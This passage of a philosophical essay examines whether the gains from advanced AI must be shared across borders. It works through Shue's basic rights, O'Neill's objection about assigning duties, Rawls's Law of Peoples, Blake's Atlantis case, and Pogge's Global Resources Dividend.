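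This shows that it would be perverse to guarantee the other rights and neglect food. It is less clear that hunger prevents a person from enjoying the right not to be tortured. She may enjoy that right fully and have a separate complaint about food. If so, we still need to know what justifies that complaint.

Tomalty finds Ashford's defence of the third step convincing but rejects the first. A right not to be assaulted may require only that nobody assault me. It is a further claim that somebody must also guard me against assault. The argument for a right to food depends on this further claim, because hunger threatens people's secure enjoyment of their rights even when nobody is violating them. But anyone who doubts that strangers must feed me will also doubt that they must guard me, so the argument assumes the kind of right it was supposed to establish. Shue replies that a right which others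 happen to respect, without any guarantee that they will continue, is of little interest to people living in real societies. Tomalty agrees that guarantees are more valuable, but holds that violating a right is still worse than failing to prevent its violation.

Tomalty is right that Shue's argument cannot persuade someone who thinks human rights only forbid harm. But that view implies that if the police watch a gang rob a family every night, they have not denied the family any universal moral right, although the family may have a complaint against them as citizens or taxpayers. Many people who call food an aspiration would be unwilling to call police protection one. Shue's argument works well against them, because they already believe in a guarantee against one common and preventable threat to life and have no good reason to exclude another.

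Tomalty also defends the more limited conclusion that subsistence should be a legal human right. Legal human rights exist partly to help people enjoy their moral rights, and people hold them primarily against their own state. A legal right to subsistence would therefore give the farmer in Mozambique a claim on the government in Maputo, and would only secondarily impose duties on anyone abroad.

### Who has to provide the food

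Onora O'Neill's objection matters more for the shareholder in California. She argues that a universal right to aid is not a genuine right until someone is assigned the duty to provide it. The farmer can have a right against everyone in the world not to be tortured, because each of them can refrain from torturing him and everyone else at the same time. But no individual can feed everyone in extreme poverty. Each helper has to choose whom to help, so none owes aid to this farmer in particular. If he goes hungry, he cannot tell whether anyone has wronged him or who it was.

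Tomalty supports the objection with the example of an employee, who can claim a suitable place to work from her employer but not from her neighbour. We cannot decide whether she is entitled to the workspace without knowing who would have to supply it. A court also cannot order compensation, or a government enforce a duty, when nobody knows whose duty it is.

One possible reply is that rich people and governments owe the farmer, and everyone else in his position, a fair contribution to institutions that assign the work of feeding people, rather than a meal. They can support such institutions without choosing between one poor person and another. The farmer could then complain about each party that refused to contribute. This reply avoids O'Neill's difficulty only if people can tell what a fair contribution is, and at present no rule settles that.

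Woodward (2002), in *Shue on Basic Rights*, argues that if everyone has a right to such a guarantee, then people have a duty to establish a world government, whose power to coerce would undermine other rights that Shue wants to guarantee. States could instead agree by treaty to secure subsistence at home and to pay into a common fund for places whose governments cannot. That guarantee would be weaker, since states can abandon treaties, but Shue asks only for reasonable protection against standard threats.

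Another reply ranks the possible duty-bearers. The farmer's own government comes first. If it fails or cannot act, the duty passes to richer countries, or to whoever can fulfil it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh borrow Jeremy Waldron's image of "waves of duty" that spread outward. The arrangement is familiar within a country, where relatives or public authorities look after a child whose parents cannot. Across borders it answers O'Neill only in part. The first wave reaches one government, but the second reaches dozens of rich states and thousands of rich people at once, and any of them can say that the others should act.

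Mancilla (2020) thinks the debate has focused too much on what rich people must do and too little on what poor people may do for themselves. She revives the right of necessity, which the seventeenth-century jurist Samuel Pufendorf defended. Suppose a man lacks food through no fault of his own, and the wealthy have refused his pleas, his money and his offers of work. Pufendorf holds that he may take what he needs from their abundance, secretly or by force, especially if he intends to pay later. A modern example is a hiker who breaks into a mountain cabin to survive a storm. Shue himself remarks that keeping the option of taking what they need may be at least as rational for deprived people as accepting rules that forbid it.

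The right of necessity largely avoids O'Neill's objection, because a hungry man can use it without first finding out who was supposed to feed him. The English judge Lord Denning feared that excusing theft on grounds of hunger would lead to lawlessness, but Pufendorf's conditions reduce that danger. A bigger limitation is that people can take only what is within reach. The farmer might take maize from a slightly better-off neighbour, but he can't take anything from a data centre in Virginia, so the burden would fall mostly on people far poorer than the shareholder.

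### The right to share in science

Article 27 of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone the right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits", and also protects the interests of authors and inventors. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh recount that Latin American delegates championed the right because they thought economic development depended on access to science, while the French jurist René Cassin regarded science as part of humanity's common heritage. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 treaty, repeated the right and required states to take steps to spread scientific knowledge.

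The article's wording may not establish a claim to a share of the gains from AI, because to share in something can simply mean to take part in it, and the article names no fraction. A right's presence in a declaration also doesn't prove that people have it morally, and the Declaration includes even a right to paid holidays. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh therefore base their human rights argument, the first of their five, on a shorter list of rights that protect basic needs, and they cite Shue among its defenders.

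Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that people can have a claim to a technology when they need it to enjoy a right such as subsistence. The claim is clearest when nothing else will do, as with a drug that can stop an epidemic or a mobile network after an earthquake. The need is then urgent enough to override the owner's right to exclusive control. They concede that most uses of AI do not yet meet this condition, although AI can help to predict extreme weather and coordinate emergency work. They also propose a looser condition, which requires only that a technology be the best feasible way to secure the right. Mobile phones have helped people in poor countries to earn a living, get medical advice and learn, without the conditions that donors attach to foreign aid.

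The looser condition is reasonable, but it requires comparing AI with the alternatives. A family exposed to malaria has a stronger claim to a mosquito net than to a medical chatbot. Two billion people have no internet access, so they could not use a free AI model themselves, although a clinic or weather service might use one on their behalf. Under either condition, the farmer's claim to AI depends on what it can do for his health or harvest, not on the size of anyone's profits.

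Whether developers must meet the claim depends on how human rights assign duties. On what Gabriel and Kasirzadeh call the institutionalist view, states bear the duty first, and developers become responsible when states fail and the developers are the ones able to help. On the interactionist view, human rights bind everyone directly, including companies. Developers should do their fair share, and perhaps more if others do nothing, but they may choose how. O'Neill's objection then applies again, because if a company may fulfil its duty by helping hospitals in Peru, a clinic in Mozambique that gets nothing has no grounds for a complaint against the company.

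The institutionalist view does better when only one party can help. Suppose a single company controls an AI system that can design a treatment for a new epidemic in time, and governments have nothing comparable. Everyone at risk knows whom to ask for help, and the company cannot say that someone else could provide it. Its control of the system singles it out, whether or not it has ever made a profit. But when people need food or cash, an oil company or a rich government can provide these just as well as an AI developer. So the human rights argument can give AI developers a special duty to share their technology, but not a special duty to share their money.

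Human rights entitle people only to a minimum, so this duty ends once everyone has it. Providing that minimum may take a smaller share of output as the economy grows. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh therefore need other arguments for the rest of their Central Claim.

### When software replaces the labourers

Suppose an American insurance company closes a call centre in a small town in the Philippines and buys a cheaper AI service to answer its customers instead. Two thousand people lose their jobs, and the shops where they spent their wages lose customers. As in the village, a lawful contract benefits both parties and harms people who had no part in it. Labour-saving machinery did some of the damage there too. Shue's three duties apply fairly easily. The insurer could give long notice and severance pay, the government could provide unemployment insurance, and others could help if both failed.

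But the flower contract hurt the villagers by both cutting their wages and taking beans off the market. The AI service doesn't reduce the food supply, so it threatens subsistence only through lost income, unless AI drives up the price of something people need, such as electricity. A dismissed worker with savings or a decent unemployment benefit may lose her career and half her income without falling below Shue's minimum. She may still have a serious complaint, but it isn't based on the right to subsistence.

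In other respects the AI case is worse. Mack could expect new jobs to appear in transporting flowers. If AI could do the new jobs as well as the old ones, the town could not expect a similar recovery, and its people might need support permanently. Developers who sell their systems as substitutes for staff also cannot claim that they didn't foresee the job losses. If they and the governments involved know that the workers will have nothing to live on, the deprivation begins to look like what Shue calls essential. Taxation is also harder. In the village one government could tax the flower money to feed the families, but the AI profits arise mainly in the United States, while the duty to protect the workers falls first on the Philippine government, which may have no way to tax those profits.

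Unlike the call-centre workers, the farmer in Mozambique never had a job that AI could take. The insurer's contract deprived him of nothing, so he cannot appeal to the duty to avoid depriving people or the duty to protect them from deprivation. Unless the rules of the world economy are keeping him poor, as Pogge argues, his claim on the shareholder rests only on the duty to aid, which is the duty O'Neill's objection applies to most directly.

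## Atlantis, Rawls's two countries and the scope of distributive justice

Once everyone has enough to live on, Shue's argument requires nothing further and Singer's requires much less. The philosopher Michael Blake imagines a world where everyone has enough and which is fully just, by whatever standard of justice one prefers. Then the island of Atlantis rises out of the sea. Every Atlantean owns a few diamonds, which make the islanders much richer than the average person elsewhere, and the question is whether they have to share. A Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that Blake co-wrote uses the example to argue against pure egalitarians, who think that economic inequality between any two people is unjust even if they have never had anything to do with each other.

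In this case wealth is the only possible ground for a claim. Nobody is hungry, the Atlanteans have never traded with, ruled or harmed anyone on the mainland, and nobody there helped them get the diamonds. Most people would probably say the islanders may keep the diamonds. A pure egalitarian has to disagree and accept that a just world can become unjust merely because its people discover that somebody else is better off.

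A duty that arises overnight is less odd than it sounds. If the Atlanteans had surfaced starving, the mainlanders would also have acquired a duty by discovering them. An egalitarian can add that the unfairness existed all along but nobody could correct it before the discovery. I think the case persuades people because the mainlanders have what they need and nobody has treated them badly, so it is hard to say what their complaint would be. If the gap itself were the injustice, the Atlanteans could reduce the injustice by throwing their diamonds back into the sea, which would help no one.

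Simon Caney, a political theorist, describes a similar situation that people tend to judge differently. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, two economic systems, one prosperous and the other extremely poor, know about each other but have no contact. A woman in the prosperous system has far more than a woman in the poor one, although they have the same abilities and needs and work equally hard. Caney can find no reason why the first woman should be entitled to more, since she differs only in being lucky enough to live in the prosperous system.

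But the poor people in Caney's example are desperate, and their desperation alone could explain why they have a claim. If they lived comfortably on half the income of the others, the case would be much like Atlantis, and a duty to share would be far less obvious. Caney's point about entitlement would still hold, because the lucky woman would not have earned her advantage. But that would entitle the other woman to part of it only if people must divide equally whatever nobody has earned. Pure egalitarians accept something close to that rule, which their critics reject.

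### The difference principle

Most philosophers who disagree about such cases start from Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice*, he asks what principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, talents or aims in life. He argues that they would accept the difference principle, which allows inequalities in primary goods, such as income, wealth and opportunities, only if the inequalities benefit the people who have least.

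Suppose a society can give everyone $20,000 a year. If it lets people earn more for difficult work, production rises, and the poorest group gets $30,000 while the richest gets $90,000. If it also cuts taxes almost to nothing, the richest group gets $300,000 but the poorest falls to $26,000. The difference principle favours allowing higher pay without the tax cut, because the poorest group then gets the most. The principle supports a share claim, since the poorest may demand to benefit from further growth however comfortable they already are. It doesn't set a fixed fraction, because their share depends on how much production would fall if taxes rose.

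Rawls applied the principle only to the "basic structure" of a single society, its main political, legal and economic institutions, which together determine what people get. Early critics found this inconsistent. Thomas Pogge called nationality "just one further deep contingency", like race or social class. If being born to rich parents cannot justify having more than others, it is hard to see why being born in a rich country should. Pogge was then defending cosmopolitanism, the view that principles of distributive justice apply to everyone in the world. Statists hold that the full principles apply only among people living under the same state.

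Rawls answered his critics in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He imagines a second agreement, between representatives of "peoples", meaning politically organised societies. The representatives do not know how large or rich their people is. They agree to keep treaties, to honour human rights, not to intervene in one another's affairs and to help societies that cannot sustain decent institutions. They do not adopt the difference principle, because they know their peoples have enough to maintain just institutions, and Rawls thinks a people needs no more than that.

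Rawls also considers three reasons for limiting inequality within a country and argues that none of them requires a limit between well-governed countries. Inequality at home can leave the poor in hardship, but this hardship ends once every people has a working liberal or decent government. It can lead people to treat poorer citizens as inferior, but citizens of a free country need not judge themselves by a richer country's income, and they can save more if they are dissatisfied. It can also corrupt politics. Rawls takes this risk seriously between countries too, and says that peoples would have to correct any unjustified effects of the organisations they set up together.

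### The industrial country and the pastoral country

Rawls's best-known argument against global equality concerns two countries with the same wealth and population. One decides to industrialise and save more, while the other is content as it is and prefers a more leisurely, pastoral life. Some decades later the industrial country is twice as rich. Rawls finds it unacceptable to tax it for the other's benefit, when both peoples were free to decide and both governments are at least decent. He objects that a global egalitarian principle with no stopping point would require payments for as long as one country was poorer than the other. A second version of the argument concerns family size. Women in both countries have equal rights, but in one of them they freely go on having many children for religious reasons, and its income per person falls behind.

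A critic in the Mises Review, a libertarian publication, asks why the same reasoning does not apply inside a country. If one brother builds up a business while the other spends his days fishing, the difference principle may require taxing the first to raise the second's income, and Rawls does not object to that. Rawls could reply that the brothers live under one set of laws, which largely determines what a business can earn, whereas each country makes its own decisions about saving, education and population. That reply is reasonable, but it means that the two-country case does not by itself show that sharing a state matters. Someone who thinks it makes no difference will want to treat the brothers and the countries alike.

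Countries also differ from brothers in that their members change. A girl born in the pastoral country fifty years later never chose her grandparents' way of life, yet she has half the income of a girl across the border. Some of the original inhabitants may not have chosen it either. Rawls counts certain undemocratic societies as decent if they respect human rights and consult the groups within them, so people may be poor because of policies they did not choose. The case is convincing only for people who did choose less wealth, because they cannot reasonably demand the money that others made by choosing differently.

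Rawls also has an argument that does not depend on choice. He imagines two countries that are each internally just, although the worst-off people in one are poorer than the worst-off in the other. A transfer could help the poorer group without making either country unjust, but Rawls writes that his theory is indifferent to whether it happens. Suppose cleaners have $15,000 a year in one country and $40,000 in the other. One might accept that the richer country need not pay, but it is harder to believe that justice gives no reason, even a weak one, to prefer the better outcome for the poorer cleaners.

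### The duty of assistance

Rawls does require rich countries to assist what he calls burdened societies. These are not aggressive, but they lack the political traditions, the skills and often the resources to sustain just or decent institutions. The aim is for these societies to manage their own affairs, and once one can, the duty to it ends, even if it is still relatively poor. Rawls compares this to saving for future generations, which he thinks is a duty until just institutions are secure and optional afterwards.

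The duty of assistance supports an unusual floor claim, in which the claimant is a society and the minimum is a set of working institutions. The farmer in Mozambique would benefit only because his society does. Rawls includes this duty among the principles that free peoples would agree to, so it is more than generosity, but he denies that it is a principle of distributive justice. Governments of well-ordered countries have to fulfil it, while AI companies would contribute mainly by paying taxes. Extreme gains from AI would not raise the minimum that the duty requires.

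Rawls says that money is often essential for reaching the target but is not enough, because he thinks a country's political culture matters most. His examples are Japan, which prospered with few natural resources, and Argentina, which had serious difficulties despite having many. He also cites the economist Amartya Sen, who studied four famines, including those in Bengal in 1943 and Bangladesh in 1974. Sen found that the main problem was governments' failure to distribute and supplement the available food, rather than a fall in food production. Advice on women's rights may therefore help more than a grant. After the Indian state of Kerala expanded women's access to education, property and politics, its birth rate fell without coercion from 3.0 in 1979 to 1.8 in 1991, below China's 2.0.

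If Rawls is right that countries become rich almost entirely through their own political culture, inequalities between well-governed countries mostly reflect what their own people did. This is much less plausible if resources, location and trading rules matter as much. Blake (2012), in *Global Distributive Justice*, observes that philosophers often disagree about global justice because they hold different views of such facts. War and corruption in many of the countries where poverty persists are some evidence for Rawls, but they may have foreign causes too, as Pogge argues in his later work.

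### Why sharing a state might matter

Blake gives two reasons why equality matters among citizens. A state restricts people's autonomy by forcing them to obey its laws, including the property and contract laws that help determine who earns what, so it owes them a justification. Blake thinks it must be able to defend its laws as terms that everyone under them would accept in a hypothetical contract like Rawls's, and that the poorest would not accept them without limits on inequality. He also thinks citizens need somewhat equal means in order to take part in democratic politics. Californians and Mozambicans do not live under one coercive legal system or vote in the same elections, so neither reason applies between them.

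Caney, in *Coercion, Justification and Inequality*, objects that this shows at most that two arguments for equality apply only within a country, and that other arguments may apply across borders. Similarly, someone might think the best argument against torture is that it violates the victim's rights, and still accept that its unreliability as a source of information is a sufficient reason to ban it. Caney also doubts that the need to justify coercion supports a demand for equality even within a country. A government might justify using force by winning elections, or by explaining its policies in public and answering objections. It would also be strange if people cared about economic equality mainly because it helped them take part in politics, since many of them do not enjoy politics much.

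The first objection seems right. To rule out global equality, Blake would have to show that no other argument supports it, and the Atlantis example is probably his best evidence for that. It suggests that inequality between strangers is not unjust in itself. But a judgement about one imaginary island cannot refute every argument for global equality, especially arguments about countries that deal with each other every day.

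Risse's *What to Say About the State* (2006) also criticises Blake's account but keeps the idea that state coercion is special. He emphasises that this coercion is pervasive and immediate, and that even international law relies on states to enforce it. Interviewed by Marshall in *Global Justice, Trade and Philosophy ... and Nietzsche Too*, Risse says that membership of a state is only one of five grounds of justice. The others are common humanity, humanity's collective ownership of the earth, membership in world society and subjection to the global trade regime. He can therefore accept duties of justice across borders. But according to the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of his book *On Global Justice*, his global principles do not demand socioeconomic equality, which he requires only within states.

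Nagel goes further and argues that there is no socioeconomic justice without a sovereign power. A state forces its citizens to obey, but it also acts in their name and treats them as joint authors of its laws, and he thinks this entitles them to object to arbitrary inequalities. Outside the state, people still have humanitarian duties to prevent starvation and murder. As *Global Justice and Two Kinds of Liberalism* explains, these duties have a threshold and do not depend on comparisons between people. On Nagel's view, then, rich people must help the farmer reach a minimum, but he cannot claim this help as a matter of distributive justice.

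Awkwardly, powerful countries could then escape demands of justice by refusing to create common institutions. Miriam Ronzoni argues that, given the power states already exercise over one another, we should ask whether such institutions ought to exist as well as whether they do. Other critics think there is already plenty of coercion across borders. Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel note that a country cannot realistically leave the World Trade Organization, because it would lose access to other members' markets. Arash Abizadeh points to border guards, who use force against people with no vote in the country they are trying to enter.

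A state coerces people when it makes its citizens buy health insurance, turns a migrant back at the border or secretly overthrows a foreign government, but these kinds of coercion need not all call for the same response. The migrant may deserve a justification for the border, and the overthrown government should never have been attacked. It is not obvious that either case entitles anyone to a limit on income inequality.

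### Trade and shared rules

In *The Boundary of Justice and the Justice of Boundaries*, Tan describes a common strategy for defending global equality, which is to show that the accepted reasons for equality within a state apply to the whole world. Charles Beitz did this with trade. He argued that if principles of justice govern the institutions through which people cooperate, and people now cooperate across borders, the principles should apply across borders too. He concluded that people choosing behind a veil of ignorance should not know their nationality either, and would choose a global difference principle.

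As an invented example, suppose AI would produce gains of $8 trillion a year under a 30 percent global tax, $6 trillion under a 50 percent tax and $3 trillion under a 70 percent tax, because higher taxes discourage investment. The taxes would raise $2.4 trillion, $3 trillion and $2.1 trillion respectively. If the poorest people benefited only from this revenue, the global difference principle would favour the 50 percent tax. The poorest would be entitled to the full $3 trillion a year, even if a fraction of it were enough to end extreme poverty.

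Atlantis does not trade, so trade cannot give anyone a claim on it. Beitz has another principle for countries that do not trade. He thinks nobody deserves the natural resources that happen to lie under their land, so he would redistribute resources to give every society a fair chance to establish just institutions and meet basic needs. The mainlanders already have just institutions and can meet their basic needs, so even this principle would let the Atlanteans keep their diamonds.

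Brian Barry doubted that trade creates duties to share. People have exchanged pottery and ornaments since prehistoric times, and Europe bought spices from Asia for centuries, but he did not think either was the kind of joint enterprise whose members owe each other fair play. If both sides agreed to the price, each already has what it was promised. His argument is persuasive for a single sale, but less so for a world economy whose rules affect nearly every job and price, and which nobody can avoid by refusing a particular purchase.

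Several philosophers therefore look for duties that go beyond humanitarian aid but stop short of global equality:

- Cohen and Sabel think that international bodies owe "inclusion" to the people their rules affect, while states owe their citizens more equal treatment.
- Darrel Moellendorf holds that duties of social justice arise in any association that is strong, largely non-voluntary, open to human control and responsible for many of the background rules of people's lives. He thinks the world economy qualifies, but that citizens of one state owe each other more.
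- Andrea Sangiovanni bases equality on reciprocity among people who together maintain a state's ability to protect them from attack and secure their property. Across borders, he limits it to the public goods that the global system itself produces.

Such views suit a world that is neither one state nor a set of isolated countries, but they are hard to apply because it is unclear how large a share "inclusion" or limited reciprocity would require. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also questions whether bad behaviour by international bodies calls for sharing at all. If the World Trade Organization imposes an unsuitable policy on a weak country, the natural remedy is to stop imposing it.

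### The luck of birth

Caney and Tan think that people can have claims on each other without trade or common rules. According to Tan, people can reasonably reject a global order that turns luck into advantages for some and disadvantages for others. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh apply this idea to technology in the third of their five arguments. They report that a child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times as likely to die before age five as a child born in a high-income country. Someone in a country where output per person is below $1,000 a year has almost no chance of earning the average income of a rich country.

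Luck egalitarians argue that it is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no fault of their own, and that others are sometimes responsible for remedying this. Since technology strongly affects how rich a country becomes, on this view those who control it should use it to give people fairer chances. The argument does not require anyone to have caused the inequality. The duty has no upper limit, because it applies for as long as unchosen inequality remains. As with human rights, some versions assign the duty to states alone, and others also to companies and individuals.

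Unfair luck does not always create a duty of justice. A man born with a weak voice cannot become an opera singer however hard he practises, which may be unfair, but nobody owes him compensation. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that many people who find the lottery of birth unfair still deny that it creates duties by itself. Some think that duties of justice arise only from a wrong or from shared institutions, and others think that a duty must be very weighty before anyone may enforce it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that we have weighty reasons to prefer fairer outcomes, and that shared institutions can be a ground of justice alongside birth luck.

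The first half of that reply mostly restates what the critics deny. The second is sensible, but it implies that the argument from birth luck may need support from something else. The figures on child deaths are shocking because the children die, and a claim to survive is a floor claim. Once everyone is safe and comfortable, unfairness can support a share claim only if it creates a duty independently of need, and Atlantis gives us reason to doubt that it does.

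Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also argue for sharing technology instead of money, because technology is an especially effective way to change people's prospects and large transfers of money are not happening. If they are right, AI is a good means of fulfilling a duty that already exists.

| View | What it supports across borders |
|---|---|
| Rawls | A floor claim, held by burdened societies until their institutions work |
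| Blake, Risse | A floor claim, but no claim to equality |
| Nagel | Neither as a matter of justice, only a humanitarian duty to meet basic needs |
| Beitz | A share claim, because countries depend on each other economically |
| Cohen and Sabel, Moellendorf, Sangiovanni | More than a floor claim, and in some cases a limited share claim |
| Caney, Tan, the birth-luck argument | A share claim, with or without economic ties |

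### A country that grows rich through AI

Suppose that by 2040 one country has become extremely rich because its companies own the best AI systems. Like Atlantis, it would owe its wealth partly to luck, since it happened to have the right universities, companies and investors at the right time. But Atlantis rose into a world without poverty. If hundreds of millions of people still lived on less than $3 a day, even Nagel and Rawls would say that rich countries had to help, though they would disagree about whether justice required it. The Atlantis example helps only with the question of what poorer countries could still claim after that help had been given.

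The AI country would also have far more dealings with other countries than Atlantis. Even the Atlanteans would have to end their isolation and sell their diamonds to the mainland to gain much from them. An AI country sells services abroad and imports minerals and components. Its companies may hire an engineer whose education Ghanaian taxpayers paid for, so Ghana loses both her work and the money spent on her training. Its government may decide which foreigners can buy advanced chips, and foreign hospitals and banks may have to accept its companies' terms.

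These connections support different claims. Mining companies are already paid for their minerals, so to show that they are owed more they need a further argument, such as that the price was unfair. Ghana may have a claim to the cost of the engineer's training, but the amount would be the same whether her employer made a billion dollars or a trillion. Rule-setting seems a better basis for a continuing claim, because people must live with the rules whether or not they agreed to them. Even then, they might be owed a say in making the rules rather than a share of the gains. For Beitz, the connections together would be enough for the global difference principle to apply. Blake could reply that they do not amount to the coercive legal system that citizens share.

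Rawls's two countries are a better model for inequality among rich societies. The AI country's investors gave up other uses of their money and might have lost it all. Suppose a wealthy European country strictly limited AI because its citizens valued their jobs and their way of life. Thirty years later, it is half as rich as the AI country. If its citizens understood the choice when they made it, the country could not fairly ask for a share of the profits.

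Few poor countries have made any such choice. A government that cannot supply reliable electricity has not chosen a pastoral life over data centres. Rawls's example also begins with equal wealth, so the later gap reflects each country's decisions, but real countries start with very unequal wealth. If people in two countries both save a fifth of their income, someone with 80,000 dollars a year can invest 16,000, while someone with 1,000 can invest 200. The two countries are equally thrifty, but only the richer one can afford to build advanced AI. Poor countries can catch up by adopting technology invented elsewhere, and some have grown very fast that way, but they start late for reasons their citizens did not choose.

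Rawls would call many of these countries burdened and would require richer ones to help them. His theory gives them no further claim once their institutions work, even if they fell behind in AI while they were too poor or badly governed to decide anything about it. The two-country case does not justify that result, because it concerns peoples who could have chosen differently.

A country that does choose to stay out can be content with its choice only if its neighbour leaves it roughly as well off as before. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh quote a warning by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that AI could reverse the gains that developing countries have made by joining the world economy. A country that relied on exporting call-centre services might then become poorer in absolute terms while AI made another country rich. Its complaint would be about that loss rather than about an opportunity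 it had turned down.

Rawls's concern about fair politics could also apply to a well-governed country. If its hospitals, banks and army all depended on AI from one foreign supplier, it would find it hard to refuse that supplier's government anything. Rawls could then object to the inequality between the two countries even if nobody was poor. But a yearly share of the AI profits would not necessarily reduce this dependence, since the supplier's government could threaten to stop paying. An alternative supplier, or a treaty that kept the service running during disputes, might protect the dependent country better.

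## Pogge's case against the world economic order

Thomas Pogge had wanted to extend Rawls's difference principle to the whole world, but he later developed an argument that does not depend on a principle of equality. It relies on the duty not to harm others, which people usually accept even if they reject every duty to share. In *Eradicating Systemic Poverty* (2001), Pogge distinguishes a positive duty to help people in distress from a negative duty not to uphold injustice or profit from it. He argues that rich states violate the negative duty by imposing economic rules on the world that foreseeably and avoidably keep people poor.

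The difference matters because many people treat helping as optional. They give to their church, their old university or cancer research and feel they have done enough. But a factory owner who poisons a village's well cannot make up for it by donating to cancer research. If Pogge is right, rich countries are more like the factory owner than the passer-by at Singer's pond.

Pogge accepts that great wealth alongside great misery does not prove injustice. If we discovered desperately poor people on Venus and could help them at little cost but did nothing, we would fail in a duty of beneficence, but we would not be treating them unjustly, because we had no part in their poverty. He argues that rich states do have a part in poverty on earth, because they shape a common set of rules and impose it on the poor, even though such severe poverty would not persist under other rules that those states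 could realistically adopt.

The duty therefore rests on harm, not affluence. A rich country that had no part in making the rules would owe the farmer in Mozambique only what it would owe the Venusians. Wealth still matters because it gives rich states the power to make the rules, and because they could change the rules without becoming badly off.

### How a ruler sells a country's oil

Pogge's main examples of harmful rules are two powers that international practice gives to whoever controls a country, however they gained power. The resource privilege is the power to sell the country's natural resources and give the buyer valid ownership. The borrowing privilege is the power to take out loans that the country must repay.

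Suppose a general overthrows the elected government of a country of 10 million people and sells 100 million barrels of its oil a year to a foreign refinery. At $60 a barrel, he takes in $6 billion a year, which he spends on his army and on apartments in Paris. The citizens never agreed to the sale, yet courts everywhere treat the refinery as the oil's lawful owner. In *Freedom from Poverty as a Human Right*, Pogge points out that companies became the recognised owners of what they bought from Sani Abacha in Nigeria and Mobutu in Zaire. By contrast, someone who buys goods from a gang that has seized a warehouse possesses them but does not own them.

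The general also borrows $5 billion at 8 percent in the country's name and spends some of it on helicopters, which he uses against the citizens. Ten years later they drive him out, and their new government owes $400 million a year in interest, or $40 per citizen. If it refuses to pay, it may struggle to borrow again. Other officers have noticed that capturing the presidential palace brings $6 billion a year, so the privileges encourage the next coup as well as paying for the last one. In *Global Institutions and the Role of Resources*, Pogge (2006) adds similar privileges concerning treaties and arms.

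Rich countries could refuse to recognise such sales and loans. A refinery that bought the general's oil would then risk losing it to the next lawful government, so he would find fewer buyers and get a lower price. Leif Wenar favours laws against buying from such rulers, but on grounds of property rather than harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks a country's oil belongs to its citizens, so a ruler who sells it without their consent is a thief even if he spends the money on them. Such laws would achieve little if other large buyers ignored them, and they might cut off money that also pays for hospitals. But they would only require rich states to stop doing something, as a negative duty does.

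### The Global Resources Dividend

Pogge's best-known remedy, the Global Resources Dividend, goes further. Governments would keep control of the natural resources in their territory but pay part of the value of whatever they used or sold into a fund for the world's poor. Pogge compares the poor to owners of preferred stock, who receive a dividend but have no vote on how the company is run. The levy could also cover pollution and the use of land.

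He suggests starting with at most 1 percent of world income. That would have raised over $450 billion in 2005, when rich countries gave $106.5 billion in official aid. Today it would raise more than $1 trillion. A charge of $2 on each barrel of crude oil, for example, would add about five cents to the price of a gallon of fuel. The general's country would owe $200 million a year, though foreign consumers would bear most of the cost through higher prices.

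Pogge estimated that it would take about $330 billion a year to bring everyone up to a poverty line of roughly $2 a day, so the fund could have covered the whole shortfall, with a little room for error. In the later book, he calculates that if poverty were a third greater than official statistics implied, the shortfall in 2001 would have been 1.2 percent of world output. Governments that reduced poverty would receive more of the money. Where rulers preferred to keep their people poor, the fund could pay poor people directly, work through charities and UN agencies, or spend the money in other countries.

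The dividend resembles a share claim because the payments rise with the value of the resources countries use. But its purpose is to provide a floor, since Pogge wants everyone to be able to meet their basic needs with dignity and expects that a small levy may be enough once severe poverty has ended. An AI company would contribute through the price of the energy and minerals its data centres need. If its profits doubled but its resource use stayed the same, its contribution would not change.

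To win over people with different philosophies, Pogge also defends the dividend with arguments that do not depend on the effects of today's rules. John Locke thought that people could take more than a proportional share of the earth only if everyone ended up better off than under proportional shares. Pogge argues that this condition does not hold for people who are born where others already own everything and who can barely earn enough to survive. Rich people pay for their oil, but the money goes mostly to other rich people, such as the Saudi royal family. This argument comes closer to treating affluence as a ground of duty, but the complaint is still about using resources without compensating the people who get very little of them, so someone who grew rich while using few resources would owe little.

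### Worse off than what?

To say that a rule harms someone, we need a baseline to compare her situation with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several objections to Pogge's choice of baseline. Alan Patten thinks Pogge compares the present with a just world, in which poor people would have the resources and rights they deserve. Anyone who lacks what she deserves is worse off than she would be in that world. But if that is enough for harm, every failure to bring about justice harms people, and the distinction between harming and not helping disappears.

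Risse compares the present with what would have happened if rich and poor had never dealt with each other, which is the more usual comparison. Since most people throughout history were very poor, trade and foreign technology may have made today's poor better off. Pogge's figures partly support this. According to Pogge, real consumption rose between 1990 and 2001 by 20.4 percent for people in the middle of the world distribution and by 12.9 percent at the tenth percentile. It fell only for the very poorest, by 7.3 percent. Income per person in rich countries rose by 52.7 percent over the same period, and Pogge concludes that rich countries deprived the poorest of a fair share of growth. That may well be unjust, but most of these people did gain, though too little.

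Pogge answers that he compares the present rules with a feasible alternative that would not leave so many people without what human rights require, rather than with the past or with perfect justice. This is a good reply to Risse, since a slaveholder who feeds his slaves better every year still harms them by keeping them enslaved, no matter how badly their grandparents lived.

Pogge is less successful in answering the claim that Africa would be just as poor if Europeans had never colonised it. He points out that without colonialism different people would be alive today, so we cannot tell a starving woman that she would have been starving anyway. But she also cannot say that colonialism made her worse off, because without it she would not exist. Pogge therefore has to rely on the separate principle that nobody should uphold extreme inequality that grew out of enormous crimes.

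Patten's objection also survives in part, because alternative rules can help people either by ending a harmful practice or by giving them something new. The citizens of the oil country are worse off because foreign courts honour the general's sales. A Global Resources Dividend would help the world's poor, but it would also help the Venusians, whose poverty our rules did not cause. The fact that a transfer could end poverty therefore shows that the poverty is avoidable, but doesn't show that the present rules cause it. Pogge could defend the dividend as compensation for the harm that the privileges do, but rich states would then owe only enough to make up for that harm.

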